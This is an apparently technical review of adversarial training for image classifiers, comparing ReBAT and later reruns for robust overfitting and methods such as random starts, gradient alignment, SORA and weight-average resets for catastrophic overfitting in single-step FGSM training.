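Wang and colleagues claim that ReBAT does not suffer from robust overfitting "even after very long training". Their evidence is a 500-epoch run of PreActResNet-18 with CutMix, where final AutoAttack accuracy was 51.32%, compared with 50.22% after 200 epochs. Without ReBAT, weight averaging with CutMix barely improved, from 49.59% to 49.70%.

The run shows that ReBAT with CutMix benefits from longer training, but not that ReBAT alone would withstand it, because CutMix prevents the late fall on this network even without ReBAT. A 500-epoch run of ReBAT without CutMix would test the claim. The practical benefit is also doubtful, because at the published speeds the 500-epoch run takes about 24 hours, while plain ReBAT reaches 51.22% in under 8.

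CutMix is more useful with the larger network. On WideResNet-34-10, adding it to ReBAT raised final robust accuracy from 54.80% to 55.72% and natural accuracy from 85.52% to 87.01%, in the usual 200 epochs. ReBAT clearly contributes here, since weight averaging with CutMix fell from 55.11% to 53.60%.

### Reruns and later comparisons

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) comes closest to an independent replication. It is by a different group but builds on ReBAT's code. Its CIFAR-10 results for PreActResNet-18 appear to come from new runs, since they differ from the original figures, and the paper describes its results as averages of three runs. ReBAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.72% at the best checkpoint and 50.70% at the end of training, with a final natural accuracy of 82.05%.

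The main finding, that robust accuracy does not fall late in training, therefore holds up. Robust accuracy is about half a percentage point below the original 51.22%, which narrows ReBAT's lead over the older methods. One possible reason is the learning rate, which Wang and Liu describe as halving at each drop (d = 2 instead of 1.5).

Wang and Liu also tried the stronger attack, raising the radius to 10/255 after the first learning rate drop. Final robust accuracy rose by 0.39 points and natural accuracy fell by 3.2 points, a trade-off close to the one Wang and colleagues found with ReBAT++. Wang and Liu advise against using the stronger attack.

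Most of their other comparisons are less informative. The ReBAT figures for CIFAR-100 and for WideResNet-34-10 without CutMix match the original paper exactly, as do those for weight averaging and KD+SWA. There does not seem to be a full replication with the published settings, several random seeds and more than one dataset.

Wang and Liu's own method adds a penalty to ReBAT that makes the output scores change evenly as the perturbation grows. The change in scores from the original image to a half-perturbed one should match the change from the half-perturbed image to the fully attacked one. At the end of training, the penalty raised natural accuracy by 0.7 points and left robust accuracy unchanged at 50.71%.

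*Robust Alignment* shares two authors with that paper and repeats the same ReBAT figures, so it doesn't count as a second replication. It focuses on correctly classified images that an attack at a tenth of the usual radius can already fool. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and with a suitable radius it improved natural accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images did serious harm. The right attack strength may depend on the image, which a single radius for the whole dataset cannot reflect.

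Wang, Ye and colleagues added this idea to ReBAT's code, along with a term that makes predictions consistent between two altered copies of each image. The best checkpoint reached 82.76% natural and 51.65% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than ReBAT's in the rerun, but only 0.5 points higher than the figure in ReBAT's original paper.

ReBAT's rank in these later papers depends on how the two accuracies are combined. On the average of natural and AutoAttack accuracy, ReBAT scores 66.4, behind KD+SWA at 66.9 and early-stopped weight averaging at 66.7. On the harmonic mean, which penalises a low value on either measure, ReBAT is narrowly ahead of both. Neither paper includes ReBAT with distillation. At λ<sub>ST</sub> = 0.5, the best checkpoint of that version averages 67.3, about the same as the 2026 method's 67.2, but its robust accuracy is 1.2 points lower.

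## Catastrophic overfitting when the training attack is too weak

The remedies for robust overfitting assume that the training attack keeps finding harmful perturbations, but a single-step attack can stop finding them. Single-step training is attractive because each update takes only two forward-backward passes, compared with eleven for PGD-10. However, models trained this way are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which their robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses.

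### How a single step stops working

The usual single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

It moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss at the original image. If the loss were linear within the radius, no allowed perturbation could do more damage. On a curved surface, the step can overshoot. Suppose that after moving t levels in the attack direction, the loss on an image is

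$$0.5+0.2\,t-0.025\,t^2$$

The loss rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.9 after 4 levels and returns to 0.5 after 8. FGSM with a radius of 8/255 moves all 8 levels in a single step, so it doesn't raise the loss, while PGD, with steps of 2 levels, would find the peak. With FGSM, the model is trained on an image with a loss of 0.5, so training doesn't target the weakness at 4 levels.

Training can produce this kind of surface by itself, because it only has to lower the loss at the point where the single step lands. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with single-step attacks of different sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though that perturbation is smaller. They call this epsilon overfitting.

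Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed model to a backdoored model, one that gives a fixed answer whenever a hidden pattern appears in the input. They trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 16/255. The final model correctly classified 80.80% of unaltered test images and 76.62% under FGSM, but none under PGD-10. On their account, the model has learned to use the FGSM perturbation to identify the correct class, which is possible because the attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label. This resembles the false mapping proposed for robust overfitting, in which the model treats patterns added by the attacker as evidence for the label. However, their measurements show that the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, so a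 pattern that identifies the class would have to be a small component of them.

### The contrast with robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting can remove nearly all of a model's robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting takes many epochs and leaves most of it intact. In a single-step run that Pan recorded every 25 batches, the main drop in robustness lasted 75 batches. Natural accuracy often rises in both cases, so it can't be used to detect either.

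The causes also differ, because PGD keeps finding harmful perturbations during robust overfitting, while the single-step attack stops finding them during catastrophic overfitting.

Catastrophic overfitting also doesn't require a lower learning rate or a large network. Zhao and colleagues trained a single-step model at a learning rate of 0.1, and it collapsed at epoch 13. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found the same collapse in a network with only one layer.

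### Random starts and shorter steps

*Fast is better than free* made single-step training practical by starting the attack from a random perturbation, as PGD does. The table gives the paper's results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255 using 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
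|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

Single-step training with random starts takes much less time than PGD training. The paper describes it as equally effective, but the paper's own table shows a gap of 4.6 points between the two methods.

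It suggests that random starts work because the training examples then cover the whole permitted range. Without them, FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, so the model never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this diversity is not crucial. They argue that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, and that the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. With a step of 8 levels from a random start, half the pixel changes reach the limit of 8 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so the average change is 6 levels. With a step of 16, every change reaches the limit and catastrophic overfitting returns.

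Both explanations fit the table, but a result in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) favours the second. Plain FGSM training with a step of only 4/255 did not collapse, even though its examples cover very little of the permitted range.

This result also means that "too weak" needs qualifying, because a shorter step makes the attack even weaker yet prevents the collapse. Collapse depends on whether the attack is accurate over the distance it travels, and a single long step is accurate only if the loss stays nearly linear. The imbalance account compares the overall strength of the attacker and the trainer, so it does not distinguish a weak attack from an inaccurate one.

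Random starts are not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger radii. At a radius of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.24% for single-step training with random starts and 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

### Gradient alignment and larger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore penalise the curvature directly, by adding this term to the training loss:

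$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is a random perturbation within the radius. If the loss is linear, the two gradients point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. In a run without the penalty, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch as the model collapsed. The penalty slows training because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

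de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, took a cheaper approach. They draw the starting noise from a range that can be wider than the attack radius and treat it as data augmentation instead of as part of the attack. They also leave out the clipping that would bring the result back within the radius.

On the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Pan uses, gradient alignment and larger noise are about equally robust under AutoAttack at 8/255, with accuracies of 47.99% and 47.77%. Ordinary random starts average 43.09%, but their result depends heavily on chance, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs.

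### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the step to the shape of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a trial step of length α. If the loss is quadratic, the step that raises it most is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

In the example with the peak at 4 levels, the gradient is 0.2 at the start and −0.2 after a trial step of 8. The fraction is then −1, and the formula gives 8/2 = 4, the location of the peak.

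A separate trial step for each image would double the attack's computation, so SORA reuses the gradients from earlier batches, which the trainer's backward pass provides with almost no extra computation, and keeps a running average of the fraction. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps α* at twice the radius. For each pixel value, it draws a random step between zero and α*. The result is a rough estimate for the whole dataset, not the best step for any particular image.

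SORA helps most on datasets where the older methods fail. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for training with larger noise. On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.56% compared with 15.52%, and its natural accuracy was 7.9 points higher. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for SORA throughout and gave each older method the best settings from its own paper. They also tried to improve the settings for some of the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

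The ablation on PathMNIST supports the adaptive step more than the idea of epsilon overfitting. Removing the adaptive step cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation between pixel values, which should matter if the problem is a lack of variety, cut it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, the rule gave the longest permitted step almost throughout, so the step length barely varied.

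The cosine between the same two gradients also provides an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. Pan saw a similar cosine fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

### Images the model is unsure about

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested which training images trigger the collapse. They divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class, then doubled the attack radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. The model tolerated stronger attacks on the most confident group, but stronger attacks on the least confident group, which it mostly misclassified, made a collapse more likely. They conclude that forcing the model to fit strongly attacked images it already gets wrong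 teaches it to rely on the perturbation.

With a finer division into 32 groups, halving the radius for the least confident group raised natural accuracy by 1.06 points and PGD accuracy by 0.47 points. The method therefore varies the radius from 4/255 to 12/255 according to confidence. With its settings, this mainly affects the eight or so images at each end of the confidence range in a batch of 128. When the model misclassifies an image, the method also lowers the target for the most likely wrong class.

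On CIFAR-10, this gave a PGD-10 accuracy of 60.44%, 4 points more than TDAT, the single-step method it builds on. Almost all of that gain disappeared under AutoAttack, a better attack, where the new method reached 48.08% and TDAT 48.06%. An older single-step method reached 48.94%. The ablation suggests that the modified labels are partly responsible for the discrepancy between attacks, since a stronger penalty on wrong classes raised PGD accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under C&W, an attack that compares output scores.

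Pan also found that the model tended to lose robustness first on test-style validation images where it favored the correct class by only a small margin. The order in which images were affected was similar in a second, independent run.

### Pan's measurements of a collapse

Pan examined the model's weights during catastrophic overfitting, whereas most explanations concern the attack or the loss surface around an image. Plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches.

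Between two successive checkpoints, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The weight average's PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44–46%. Some of this stability is expected because, with Pan's decay of 0.9995, the latest 100 updates make up only 5% of the average, so results over more epochs are more informative. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark in which the current weights collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

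Pan then measured loss and robustness along the straight line from the average weights to the current weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but for checkpoints after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that because the training loss barely changes with this movement, the noise of random batches lets the weights drift out of the robust region, and training does not correct the drift.

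There are three reasons to be cautious about this conclusion:

- Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which normally keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for a perfect fit. If the measured loss includes it, 7.5% of a loss of 1.8 is more than a third of what training could still remove.
- Averaging usually lowers the loss by itself. The average is therefore a poor substitute for the current weights just before the collapse, and comparing against it could hide a real fall in training loss.
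- Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction. Random noise would not produce one, so training may be pushing the weights towards the collapse after all.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average when a collapse begins. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to this average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes no more than five in total. The 8-point threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points.

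Pan's method combines the reset with a new form of single-step training that penalises differences between the model's output scores on unaltered and attacked images. In four CIFAR-10 runs, it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the runs collapsed. The best earlier single-step method in the benchmark, NuAT, reached 50.10%, and PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%. The main advantage of Pan's method is speed, as it takes about 1.05 hours compared with about two for PGD training.

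The evidence for the reset is limited, because it triggered in only one of the four runs. Without the reset available, two of four runs collapsed, but one of those two random seeds did not trigger it when it was available. Pan notes that even adding measurements can change which runs collapse. The best evidence comes from variations on the one run that triggered the reset. That run finished at 50.61% with the normal threshold and at 49.99% with a single reset at a fixed epoch. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94%, because the average had already deteriorated.

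The reset failed on plain FGSM training. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 38.34%, hardly better than the 37.28% that the benchmark reports without resets. The averaged weights soon follow the current weights out of the robust region, so resetting to them no longer restores robustness. The reset also relies on validation accuracy to detect the collapse, but in one collapsed run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while robustness on the test images fell.

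Pan wrote this preprint alone and did not retrain the competing methods, but took their results from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The 0.35-point lead over NuAT is small enough to need an independent comparison.

### Could one mechanism explain both kinds of overfitting?

In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) propose over-memorisation as a common cause of all three types of overfitting. They define it as a sudden rise in the model's confidence on certain training images, which the model then remembers even if training no longer includes them.

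They first studied ordinary training. After the first drop in learning rate, the share of CIFAR-10 training images that were easy (with a loss below 0.2) rose by 20%. Removing all easy images narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.63 points. Removing only those that had become easy after the drop narrowed it to 4.42, while removing only those that were already easy widened it to 5.57. When they removed the easy images, the loss on the newly easy ones rose by only 0.01.

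In adversarial training, confidence also jumped at the onset of both robust and catastrophic overfitting. About 90% of the images on which the model was most confident were the same with and without an attack. The Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM) framework therefore uses the loss on the unaltered image to decide which images to treat. One version removes images whose loss is below a threshold, and the other augments them repeatedly until their loss exceeds the threshold or it reaches a set number of attempts.

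The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first under PGD-20 and then under AutoAttack. RandAugment applies random image changes.

| Treatment | PGD-10 training (%) | Single-step training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.16 / 42.70 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DOM, removing images | 52.52 / 32.90 | 47.09 / 17.10 |
| RandAugment on its own | 47.84 / 44.27 | 84.63 natural, 0.00 / 0.00 robust |
| DOM, repeating RandAugment | 50.39 / 46.62 | 50.10 / 42.53 |

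Removing images made PGD-trained models almost 10 points less robust under AutoAttack than no treatment, although it appeared to work under PGD-20. Repeated augmentation did better, preventing the collapse in single-step training and reducing robust overfitting, but accuracy under AutoAttack still fell by 1.8 points from the best checkpoint. Augmentation doesn't always work, since single-step training on CIFAR-100 with AugMix ended at 0% robust accuracy.

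DOM helps with both problems, but that does not show that they have the same cause, especially since DOM is so broad. For single-step training on CIFAR-10, the loss threshold is 2.0, so DOM treats every image whose correct class has a probability above 13.5%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.6, which is the loss of a model that guesses at random. At these thresholds, DOM treats almost every image the model has begun to learn, not just those it has memorised.

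High confidence may also result from catastrophic overfitting. Once the single-step attack stops working, the model is in effect training on unaltered images and becomes more confident about them. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the attack still works, and the model becomes confident by fitting images that are hard to classify. More attack steps normally prevent catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting still occurs in PGD-10 training.

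In both failures, training lowers the loss in a way that does not make the model robust on new images. It is unclear whether they share a more specific mechanism. Lin and colleagues leave the theory open, as does *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which restates their account. Checkpoints as frequent as Pan's could help test whether over-memorisation causes the collapse. If it does, confidence on unaltered training images should jump before the single-step attack begins to fail. If over-memorisation is only a consequence, the attack should fail first.
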